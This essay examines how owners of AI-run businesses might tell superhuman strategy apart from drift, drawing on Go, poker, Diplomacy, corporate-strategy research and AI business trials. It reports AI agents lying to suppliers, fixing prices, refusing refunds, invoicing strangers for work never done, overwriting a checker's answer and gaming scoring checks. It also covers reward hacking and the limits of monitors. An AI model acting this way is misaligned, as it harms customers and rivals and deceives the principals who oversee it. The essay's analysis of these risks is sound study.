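# When an AI-run organization's superhuman strategy looks like misalignment

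## AI-run organizations, drift, and a Go move that looked like an error

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most of the decisions, including the strategic ones. Its principals are the people it exists to serve and answers to, such as owners, a board or a government. A few small AI-run shops and online businesses already exist, and most lose money. The harder case will be a future organization that plans better than people can, so that its principals often cannot tell why it acts as it does. Some of its best decisions may look from the outside just like those of an organization that has stopped working for its principals.

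Nobody has yet observed such an organization, so this example is invented. A woman owns forty kitchenware shops, and an AI system runs them. For two years the system buys, prices and advertises much as a good human manager would, and profits rise. Then, within a week, it drops its best-selling pans, signs a nine-year lease on a refrigerated warehouse and starts paying its smallest suppliers in advance. When the owner asks why a kitchenware company needs refrigeration, she gets several hundred pages of demand forecasts that she cannot connect to the warehouse.

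The system may have found a market that no kitchenware retailer has entered, and the plan may double the value of her company. Or it may have started to pursue something she does not want, such as sheer size, and the warehouse may be a step toward that. Drift is a growing gap between what an organization pursues and what its principals want. It requires no malice. It would be enough for the organization to slowly start treating a sales target as the goal of the whole business.

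Either way, the warehouse plan is a novel strategy, meaning a course of action that no human organization is known to have taken and whose reasons the principals cannot follow when the organization adopts it. A novel strategy may serve the owner or work against her, and she cannot tell which from its oddness alone.

She could install a monitor. The usual kind, an anomaly detector, flags behavior that departs by more than a set amount from a baseline, which is a record of normal behavior. For the shops, the baseline might be their own two years of orders and prices, or the habits of human-run chains. A refrigerated warehouse would surely trigger a flag. If the system is serving the owner, that flag is a false positive, and false positives cost money. She may freeze the lease and lose the site, or replace the system with a less inventive one. A system that learns from her vetoes may also stop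 proposing anything a human manager wouldn't.

### How far AI-run organizations have come

The closest real example to the kitchenware chain is a single boutique in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, put an AI agent named Luna in charge of it. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and vendors, while people greet customers and restock shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon gives each of its shops and cafés a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. No human makes the decisions, which is new. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* points out that the "AI CEOs" a few companies had announced earlier were decision-support tools, and that human executives kept the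 major decisions.

These businesses have often behaved strangely, and the explanations so far have been unflattering. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had written those rules itself and lost track of them. At Andon's café in Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An owner could have stopped the glove order without losing anything. According to a member of Andon's staff cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026),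 the likely cause was that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time.

Other oddities were misconduct. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unsolicited emails that the providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices, billing strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. After 72 hours, none of the models had earned any revenue. Almost any baseline drawn from honest firms would have correctly flagged the switch to invoices.

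The newest models did better on conduct than on profit. In a test that began on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One venture listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a printer of same-day funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503. Most human start-ups would also have lost money after three days, and ranking by profit over so short a period favors the models that spend least.

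Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, is running a longer trial. On November 9, 2026, it launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses Skyfall bought for the purpose. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports mixed early results. One business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent. Another is still 3 percent below its level at purchase, though Skyfall's release describes it as stable after five years of decline. The third had been on the system for a week. Skyfall supplied these figures, which cover roughly two months, and nobody knows how the businesses would have done under a competent human manager.

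During a routine website update, Steve's growth agent assigned the deployment to its engineering agent, which sent it back. The task kept passing between them because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve then rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides what happens when agents disagree. Any human manager might have made the same change, and the reason for it can be explained in a sentence. But when an organization edits its own procedures, it also changes what is normal for it, so an owner who had used the old routines as her baseline would need a new one.

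Steve-001 does not fully meet the definition of an AI-run organization. In July, according to PYMNTS, Skyfall planned to leave humans only the legal and regulatory duties: signing the acquisition papers, setting up banking, and filing taxes. By the launch, a human owner was setting the direction and approving the most important decisions. Software that Skyfall AI calls a policy engine checks each proposed action against the owner's rules, based on the type of decision, the spending, and the effect on customers. It then runs the action, runs it and notifies the owner, requests approval, or blocks it. A $30 refund might go through automatically while a larger one waits for approval. This works well for refunds, but with a refrigerated warehouse, the owner would receive a request for approval and still have no idea whether to grant it.

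Skyfall's researchers built a simulator, Mini Amusement Parks, to test how good AI agents are as strategists. A player runs a theme park for 50 days on easy or 100 on medium, takes one action each morning and tries to end with the most valuable park. Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, found that human experts beat the best agents by a factor of 11.4 on easy and 15.3 on medium. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached 8.80 percent of the human ceiling on easy. The models planned ahead poorly. In 14 runs, models other than GPT-5 paid to research an expensive roller coaster, and in 13 of those they never built it.

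The comparison put the AI agents at a disadvantage. The human scores came from an online leaderboard whose players could retry layouts freely and share strategies, while the agents usually had only the manual. The models also date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that models already outperform the human score in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, although that score comes from one person. More recent evidence comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which one segment takes an experienced player two to four hours. Early models scored well below an expert, but Epoch AI reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched top players.

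So the owner of an AI-run business today should probably treat strange conduct as a mistake. That advice holds only while the agents are worse at business than she is. People who write about AI usually use a game of Go as their example of a machine that was the stronger player when the experts watching did not yet know it.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game, and the second took place on March 10.

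About an hour into the game, AlphaGo, playing black, left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played move 37 in a largely open area on the right. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it toward the edge. Players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played on the fifth. The traditional objection is that pressing from so high up gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side in return for vague influence over the center.

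Many who saw the move wondered whether it was an error. A human assistant was placing the stones for AlphaGo, and David Silver, a leading member of the DeepMind team, recalled that Go players suspected the assistant had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his recollection and one from Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Their in-house commentator stopped talking for a moment, and the group, which included people who had helped build the program, then spent an hour or two debating what the plan might be. In Seoul, one of the match commentators double-checked his screens for an error, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

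Fan Hui, the European champion, also found the move odd at first. He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had since advised the team, playing the program many times. After about ten seconds, he saw how the move worked with the black stones already on the board. He said it was "not a human move" and began calling it beautiful.

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This was an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, though people sometimes mistake it for the odds that the move would succeed. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it had begun its training on thousands of expert games. A separate part of the system, the value network described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, predicted who would win. A move that a human was unlikely to play could therefore still lead to a position that the value network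 rated highly.

The one-in-ten-thousand figure is, in effect, the reading of an anomaly detector with human Go as its baseline. Such a detector would have flagged both move 37 and Lee's move 78 in game 4, to which DeepMind gave the same odds. Move 78 set up Lee's only win, after AlphaGo answered it with real errors. The detector could have given a similar reading if the assistant had put a stone in the wrong place. The reading also depends on whose games make up the baseline. Before searching ahead, KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, puts about a quarter of its weight on move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, so the move would be ordinary against a baseline of KataGo's games.

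AlphaGo won the game some three hours later and the match 4–1. Lee said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him it was creative. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, called the move critical to the win. But later analysis with KataGo rates it as a good move that barely changed the balance, and rates Lee's reply as sound. AlphaGo would quite possibly have won without the move. The victory showed that AlphaGo was the better player, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about the quality of any one move.

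### Where the Go analogy is weak

The story of move 37 should give the owner of the kitchenware shops only a little encouragement. Go has a fixed rule for winning that players and spectators accept before the game starts, but her company doesn't. She wants profit, but it isn't clear over which years. She may also care about her staff and the family name, and may never have decided how much profit she would give up for either. A plan can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another.

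She will also have to wait longer for a result than the spectators in Seoul, who had one the same day. The warehouse lease runs for nine years, during which fashions, interest rates and competitors will all change. If the company does well or badly in year six, she will struggle to say whether the warehouse was the cause. And she has to decide before she sees how the plan turns out, whereas nobody in Seoul had to approve move 37, and the commentators could wait for the result.

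The biggest difference is that AlphaGo's goal was never in doubt. Its designers had trained it to win at Go, and it could do nothing except place stones. The worst anyone suspected was a blunder or a misplaced stone. The owner of an AI-run organization also has to consider that a brilliant plan may not be meant to benefit her. The organization moves money, signs contracts and hires people, any of which can serve ends other than hers, and greater skill would make it harder to spot when they do.

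### Why principals fail to follow a strategy

"She cannot follow it" can describe at least three different difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

The owner may lack a concept. The professionals who watched move 37 could see the whole board, and the possible continuations were not especially complicated, but they had no sense that such an exchange, in such a position, could be good. Fan Hui had picked up some of that sense from months of games against the program. In the shops, the system might sort customers by a pattern that retailers have no name for, so that all its forecasts depend on something the owner has never learned to see. More pages of forecasts will not help her, because she needs to be taught to see the pattern, and that may take a long time.

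Sometimes a strategy has too much detail for a person to follow. Suppose the system resets 40,000 prices every night. The owner could understand any one change, and a shop manager would accept the reason for it, but the strategy lies in how the changes fit together, and no one can hold them all in mind. A summary would help if it kept the parts that matter. But the system would most likely write it, so the owner would be relying on the system she set out to check.

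Or she may have too little time. Given a month with the forecasts and a patient adviser, she would understand the warehouse decision, but the landlord wants an answer by Friday. Lanctot's colleagues in London could spend an hour or two on a single move because they were not playing. The principals of an organization that makes thousands of decisions a day can't spend that long on each one, and slowing the organization down may sacrifice much of its value.

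These difficulties often occur together, and an owner who misjudges which one she faces will waste her effort. She might extend a deadline when she lacks a concept she needs, or study retail theory when the problem is that there are 40,000 prices to check. Meanwhile, she has a lease to decide on and an alert from the anomaly detector. Her situation raises the questions of whether flagging anomalies penalizes competence and how principals can check what they do not understand.

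## The view that strange strategies are what competence looks like

One answer to the owner of the kitchenware shops is that she should have expected something like the warehouse when she hired a system that plans better than people do. If the system always did what a good human manager would do, the shops would earn roughly what they would under that manager. To earn more, the system has to make some different choices. On this view, a rule that blocks every flagged plan limits her to roughly what a human planner could achieve, even though she is paying for a superhuman one.

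The harm done by such a rule would also vary a great deal from one decision to the next. Suppose the owner vetoes any plan that is too far from ordinary retail practice. She loses nothing when the best available plan is an ordinary one, and she loses the most when a plan she vetoes is far better than any she would allow. A mediocre system produces few good unusual plans, so the owner loses more to the veto as the system improves.

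The argument has a gap, because an organization can also beat its rivals by doing ordinary things well. A system that never forgot an order or overpaid a supplier would outdo many managers without making any strange decisions. Only gains from better strategy require departing from normal practice. Those gains matter in business because a plan that everyone knows is profitable attracts competitors until most of the profit is gone.

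The Go program AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver recalled that it first discovered many of the same joseki, or set corner sequences, that people had refined over centuries. Later, he said, it dropped some of them for sequences that nobody knew, and top players now study those. Compared with human games, its corner play would have looked more normal for a while and then less normal, though it was improving the whole time. An observer who saw only the last stage could not have told whether the program had outgrown the human sequences or never learned them.

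Skilled agents also sometimes rediscover strategies that people already know. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Learning agents built on a method called LOLA arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy theorists had known for decades, in which a player starts by cooperating and betrays only in reply to betrayal. A later method, M-FOS, arrived at a form of extortion that theorists had described only about ten years earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had run M-FOS somewhat earlier, the same behavior would have counted as a machine's discovery. As with move 37, how strange the behavior looks depends on the baseline, which here is what theorists had already described when the agents were run.

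### Libratus and the bets that bad players make

Poker resembles business more than Go does, because the players stake money and cannot see everything that matters. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players may bet everything they have at any time. Professionals usually base the size of a bet on the pot, the money already on the table. Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, said that with $100 in the pot a player might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Even with the second-best hand possible, an opponent could spend five minutes trying to decide whether it was bluffing.

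The professionals knew about overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, but had long ignored them. Many bad players bet all their money for no good reason, so the professionals had come to see a huge bet as a sign of a bad player. They were probably right about the people they had played against.

They had missed that a larger bet allows more bluffing. Take a simplified last round in which the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing. If the pot is $100 and the bet is $100, the opponent risks $100 to win $200, and calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, and calling breaks even when just under half the bets are bluffs. If the bettor bluffs in that proportion, calling and folding earn the opponent the same on average. But everyone will fold to a player who bluffs too rarely at that size, and a player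 who bluffs too often will go broke.

So a good overbet and a bad one can look identical, even after both players have shown their cards. They differ in the mix of hands the player bets this way over hundreds of bets. Each evening the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held that day, which a human opponent would not have shared, and the professionals still lost. The warehouse lease may be similar. If it makes sense only as one of twenty commitments, the owner could study it for a month and learn little about whether it was wise.

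The professionals did come round. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and many players now train with bots.

### Diplodocus builds a navy

Diplomacy is even closer to an organization's situation. Players control the European powers in the years before the First World War, and they need allies to do well. They all write their orders, then reveal them simultaneously. In the Gunboat variant, players may not talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. Diplodocus, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, plays Gunboat at a superhuman level. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a sister program, told Dharna and colleagues how Diplodocus tends to play.

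Experienced players run Germany as a land power, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets in the early game and sent them against Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan left the western border weak and depended on France not attacking. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they did not see a Germany made up of fleets as a threat. The opening worked very well, partly because opponents misread it, which suggests that it would lose some of its value once they understood it.

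In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned all its home territory. A power can build new units only at home, so this left it unable to replace its losses. It pushed into areas that were easier to defend, later fought its way back into England and finished in an extremely strong position. Anyone judging it halfway through by the standards of good human play would have thought it was collapsing.

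Zijlstra has adopted much of this. When attacked, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia and worries less about his home centers, which in one tournament helped him keep pace with the program for a long time. But he still won't play the full German opening. It commits everything to one alliance at the start, whereas experienced players learn to wait, see who looks friendly and then work with that player. Zijlstra suspects that he and other experts would get better average results by copying Diplodocus, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have played very well.

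Zijlstra's refusal to play the opening is a problem for the view that strategies look strange simply because they reflect superior knowledge. He understands the opening and believes it is better on average, but he wants steadier results, and the program's training rewarded high average results. Dharna and colleagues see the same pattern in Libratus's overbets. They say systems trained on expected reward tend to use up the safety margin that human experts keep.

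The owner of the shops may care about that margin more than Zijlstra does, because he can always play another game. Suppose a plan is equally likely to triple the value of her company or wipe it out. On average, it multiplies the value by 1.5. A system that staked the whole company on such a plan ten times would multiply the company's value almost 58-fold on average, but would leave her with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Even though the system's arithmetic was correct, she would be right to call this a failure to serve her, unless she had told it that she cared only about the average.

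Another of Zijlstra's stories bears on her position. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centers, which players usually take as an act of war. It then made several moves that had no tactical purpose but seemed to offer friendship, such as repeatedly supporting his units. When he came to trust it and left himself a little open, it launched a crippling attack. Within the rules, this was excellent play. The odd moves were competent, and they worked by misleading the player who was trying to interpret them.

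### Companies that investors find hard to value

Human firms offer evidence on a larger scale, though their strategies are much less strange. The shareholders of a public company are in roughly the owner's position, because they depend on managers who know more than they do and have to judge a strategy before its results are in. Many rely on securities analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and recommend which shares to buy.

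Litov, Moreton and Zenger (2012), in *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox*, measured how unusual the combination of businesses was at each of about 7,600 publicly traded US companies from 1985 to 2007. Companies with more unusual combinations were generally worth more, but analysts were less likely to follow them, and investors marked their shares down for that. Benner and Zenger (2016), in *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy*, call this a "discounted premium" because uniqueness raised a company's value, but the effort of working out that value took away some of the gain. Analysts who did follow unusual companies covered fewer others, which suggests that each one took more work.

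Monsanto became the standard example. In 1999 the brokerage PaineWebber argued that valuing the company properly required expertise in pharmaceuticals, agricultural chemicals and agricultural biotechnology. Different Wall Street analysts covered those industries, and PaineWebber's own staff found that even coordinating their schedules took a lot of effort. They concluded that Monsanto would probably have to change its structure. Vermeulen (2011), in *The corrosive influence of an analyst's lunch break*, mocks this as breaking up a company because three people could not find time to meet. He gives the analysts too little credit, because their report also judged that the combination was failing in practice. But other companies did split up or sell businesses to become easier to follow. Arthur Stromberg, who began a spin-off as chief executive of URS Corporation, said of analysts, "Give them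 something easy to understand, and they will go with it."

More recently, *The technological uniqueness paradox* (Fan, Litov and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' patent portfolios, scoring a company as more unique the less its mix of technologies resembled its competitors'. The more unique companies performed better on average. They also paid more to raise equity capital, and analysts were more likely to drop them, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Unique but Undercovered*. The study found that unusual companies gained less from their competitors' inventions because they had less use for them, a disadvantage unrelated to being misunderstood. An AI-run kitchenware chain with a refrigerated warehouse would probably have the same problem, because it could learn little from other kitchenware chains' experience.

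### When oversight favors the ordinary plan

Benner and Zenger turn these findings into an argument about governance, the best account so far of how a monitor could do harm. They start from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, so the average quality falls, and so does the price.

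The same problem can affect strategies. A lasting advantage has to be hard for rivals to copy, and investors usually cannot work out a strategy that rivals cannot. Suppose half of all unusual plans would make a company worth $150 million and the other half would make it worth $50 million. Investors who cannot tell them apart will value the company at $100 million under either. An ordinary plan that anyone can assess would make it worth $110 million, and investors will pay that. A manager who has found one of the $150 million plans would therefore see the share price fall when she announced it. If her pay depends on the share price, she will be tempted to choose the ordinary plan, and shareholders will lose $40 million of value that they never knew was available. Unlike the seller of a car, a manager decides how hard her product will be to judge.

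Most research on corporate governance concerns a different danger, that managers will serve themselves or shirk. Benner and Zenger argue that two of the usual remedies backfire when the manager is honest and her plan is hard to judge. Stock options tie her more closely to a price that undervalues such plans. Independent directors are harder for her to control, but they tend to know less about the business, so they may press her toward something more familiar. Research that Benner and Zenger cite offers some evidence for both effects. Chief executives cut long-term investment when they held options they could cash in, and outside directors gave way more readily than insiders when the press criticized a company's strategy.

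The parallel with AI is fairly direct. An anomaly detector resembles an outside director who knows what retailers normally do but little about this one. A system that learns from the owner's vetoes has the same incentive as the manager to prefer plans that look sensible. The owner would find the damage hard to see, because she would get a steady supply of reasonable proposals, few flags, and no record of the better plans the system had stopped proposing.

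Benner and Zenger expect large, informed shareholders with long horizons to do better, because they have reason to study a strategy and can wait for it to pay off. Jana Oehmichen and colleagues tested something close to this on about 900 listed US companies over twelve years. The University of Göttingen reported in *Research team shows importance of investors on uniqueness of company strategies* (2021) that "dedicated" investors such as pension funds influenced how unusual a company's strategy was and were more likely to encourage unusual ones. These investors were patient, but they also looked closely at the strategies and could recognize what was good in them. The owner can be just as patient, but she may not be able to recognize what is good in her organization's strategy.

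Secrecy complicates the remedy. Benner and Zenger note that if Walmart's share price had been accurate in the early 1980s, rivals would have learned from it that Walmart's strategy was worth copying while they could still catch up. For this reason, managers sometimes deliberately keep investors uninformed. An AI-run organization could have the same honest reason for keeping its plans from the public, but that reason would not justify keeping them from an owner who can keep a secret.

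### How much the company studies can support

An unusual set of businesses can be hard to analyze without being beyond human understanding. Three competent analysts working together could have understood Monsanto. They lacked time and a convenient division of labor, but they didn't need any concept that no human had. *Investors' attention and the paradox of technologically related diversification* (Morandi Stagni and Santaló, 2025) supports this. It found that companies spread across technologically related businesses could improve their valuations by using clearer, more familiar language in patent disclosures, which suggests that investors could grasp the strategy once it was explained plainly. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for the reasoning behind the warehouse.

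Investors do not dislike difference in itself, either. *The Stock Market, Product Uniqueness, and Comovement of Peer Firms* (Hoberg and Phillips, 2012) used computer text analysis to compare companies' products and found that companies with more unusual products had higher valuations than matched peers. Some investors may even like the unusual too much. *Why Investors Throw Money at Eccentric CEOs* (Simmons, 2024) reports that nonconformist executives attract money but are not always a safe bet. How hard a strategy is to judge seems to matter more than how far it is from the norm, and a monitor that measures only distance would miss that.

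The discount may be less of a mistake than it looks. In the example above, investors who paid $100 million for an unusual plan made no error, since such plans were worth that much on average. Given what she knows, the owner might also be right to refuse the warehouse, even if it would have doubled her company's value. However, Morandi Stagni and Santaló found evidence of mispricing. The companies they studied kept beating the market's expectations, by an amount that depended on how much attention investors gave them. Higher returns alone would not prove mispricing, because investors may demand them for bearing uncertainty, but the link with attention suggests that investors had overlooked something.

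Economists have disputed a related discount for decades. An influential estimate for 1986 to 1991 held that the average diversified company destroyed about 15 percent of the value its businesses would have had on their own. Villalonga (2004), in the *Journal of Finance*, describes later research in which that discount vanished or became a premium. One group attributed half or more of the discount to businesses that were already valued at a discount when diversifying companies bought them. Comparisons of unusual and ordinary companies can go wrong in the same way, in either direction. For example, successful companies may have more money to spend on unusual ventures, in which case uniqueness would accompany high value without causing it.

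Even a reliable average would be of little help to the owner in judging one lease. Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger argue in *Strategy Science* that companies may differ so much that the average effects in strategy research offer a particular firm only limited guidance. The averages also come from plans that human managers devised and were prepared to defend to a board. An AI system may produce odd plans unlike any a board has seen, and the share of good ones could be higher or lower.

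The largest difference concerns motive. Benner and Zenger assume managers who mean well and ask what happens when investors cannot see their good intentions. They do not deny that other managers serve themselves, and they point out that both kinds can choose strategies that fail to maximize shareholder value. The owner of the shops does not know which kind of manager she has. If she relaxes her oversight to get the unusual plans, she also gives a drifting system more freedom. If she tightens it, she may lose the best work of an honest one.

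## The view that strange strategies deserve suspicion

People who study how AI systems fail see a danger in the way these systems find plans. The danger exists even if a system is not malicious and has not drifted over time.

A system that plans by search considers many courses of action and keeps the one that scores highest. The owner of the kitchenware shops might have told her system to maximize three years' profit, as forecast by a model of her market. The forecasts will be fairly good for what kitchenware shops usually do, because the model's data came from those activities. They may be much too high or much too low for a refrigerated warehouse.

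Suppose the system compares 100 plans, each of which would earn the owner $1 million. Ninety are ordinary, and their forecasts are off by at most $50,000. Ten are unfamiliar, and their forecasts can be off by up to $500,000 either way, with every error in that range equally likely. More than 99 times in 100, the plan with the highest forecast will be one of the unfamiliar ones, and on average it will look about $400,000 better than it is. So the owner will almost always get an unfamiliar plan with a high forecast, though it is no better than the other 99. In a real company the plans would also differ in true value, and the highest forecast would usually be due partly to the plan's real value and partly to error.

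Reward hacking is the more serious form of this problem. It means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the objective's designers would reject if they understood it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how it develops in training. At first, high scores go with good work. Strong optimization then pushes the system toward behavior that was rare in the evaluator's own training, where the score stops tracking quality. They also point out that any single score combines things people would want to distinguish. A valid proof and an invented one may get the same mark, just as a month's sales figures look the same whether customers were well served or misled.

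In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply this to strategies that people cannot understand. When the objective might be wrong, they see two explanations for such a strategy: it may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that scored well because it led somewhere so unfamiliar that the reward was wrong there. They warn that people cannot be counted on to notice this question, let alone answer it. In their account, move 37 was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified.

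The problem may also be spread over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when no single step would earn the reward but two or more together do. In an invented example, the owner's accounts value stock at suppliers' list prices. The system could get small suppliers to raise those prices by paying them in advance, and build a big warehouse to hold more of the overvalued stock. The company would look richer on paper, and an auditor who examined either step alone would find little wrong.

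### One search, two kinds of discovery

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization produces both breakthroughs and exploits, and they describe a system that produced both. In FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind, a language model writes and revises short programs, and an automated evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, recalled that FunSearch also found where the correct answer used for checking was stored in memory, and changed that answer to make it easier to reach.

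In another of their cases, the exploit at first looked like a breakthrough. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which a character called the Oracle lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Reaching her takes fighting, route planning and careful use of supplies, and earlier learning methods often failed. An agent trained with Motif, a method that rewards whatever a language model judges to be progress, succeeded in 40 percent of attempts.

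The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called the yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster's appearance changes at each step, so a monster beside the agent often ended up looking like the Oracle. The scoring program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success. Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent had explored more deeply and so encountered rarer features of the game. If they were right, the agent's greater ability to explore was a reason to monitor it more closely.

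The case closest to the owner's comes from the shooting game Doom. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that in some runs kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. It could also move in a way that put out a fireball as it began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy fails in the real game because it usually visits situations far from the imitation's training examples, where the imitation is wrong. Similarly, when a system tests its plans against a forecast of the kitchenware market, a plan that looks unbeatable may be relying on an error in the forecast.

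A strategy can also work as intended and still be unwelcome. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years refining the controllers of their tokamak, a machine that holds very hot plasma in a magnetic field. An AI controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which they had thought impossible. It used coils meant for another purpose, in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The engineers had always avoided this, but nobody had written the rule into the controller's objective. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the AI team not to use it again. After the team took those coils away and retrained the controller, it managed the plasma without the strain.

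That outcome is fairly encouraging, since one added constraint removed the danger and kept most of the benefit. But it depended on physicists who knew what would break. The owner of the shops may not know what the warehouse plan strains, and the damage to her company might not be visible for years.

### Profitable misconduct in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs has looked for similar behavior in a business setting. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

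Models that misbehaved have repeatedly come out ahead on the money-only score. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Claude World, a website that reposted details of the test, quotes the model's end-of-year review, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among the ways it had saved money. A later model, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

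Claude Opus 5 said that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which competitors would divide up products or agree on minimum prices. It broke 11 truces, and it paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games.

The fullest comparison is in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Because models often misremember prices, Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one email that met this test, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. Opus was paying $1.35 and had asked for $1.00 but been refused. The new supplier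 then matched the false price.

| Model | Average balance after a year, playing alone | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
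| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

An owner who saw only the balances could not have identified the honest model, and if she had assumed that cheating pays, she would have picked the wrong one. This does not mean that honesty costs nothing. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Andon found no deception by the model, which earned much less than its predecessors. But the model also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine nearly empty, so its low profits may have had little to do with its honesty.

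These results give more reason to suspect profitable agents than strange ones. Inventing a rival quote is an old trading trick. The email looked normal, and an anomaly detector built on the habits of human buyers might well have let it through. Andon caught the lie because it could read the model's reasoning and look up the real price. The test was also a simulation in which no customer lost money, and a model that believes its business is simulated may bluff more freely than it would in a real one. Still, the tests show that agents told to make money will sometimes use means their owners would probably forbid, and that owners can't detect this from profits alone.

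### When a mistake passes for genius

Farquhar and colleagues give two explanations but leave out a more ordinary one, that the system has made a mistake. People who have learned to respect a machine can find its mistakes hard to see. The usual example comes from chess.

In the first game of their 1997 match, IBM's computer Deep Blue was losing to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when it moved a rook for no visible purpose. It resigned one move later. According to Frederic Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team, he and Kasparov looked for a reason that evening and decided that the computer had probably calculated that the more natural move would lose by force, twenty or more moves ahead. But Nate Silver, who interviewed Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random.

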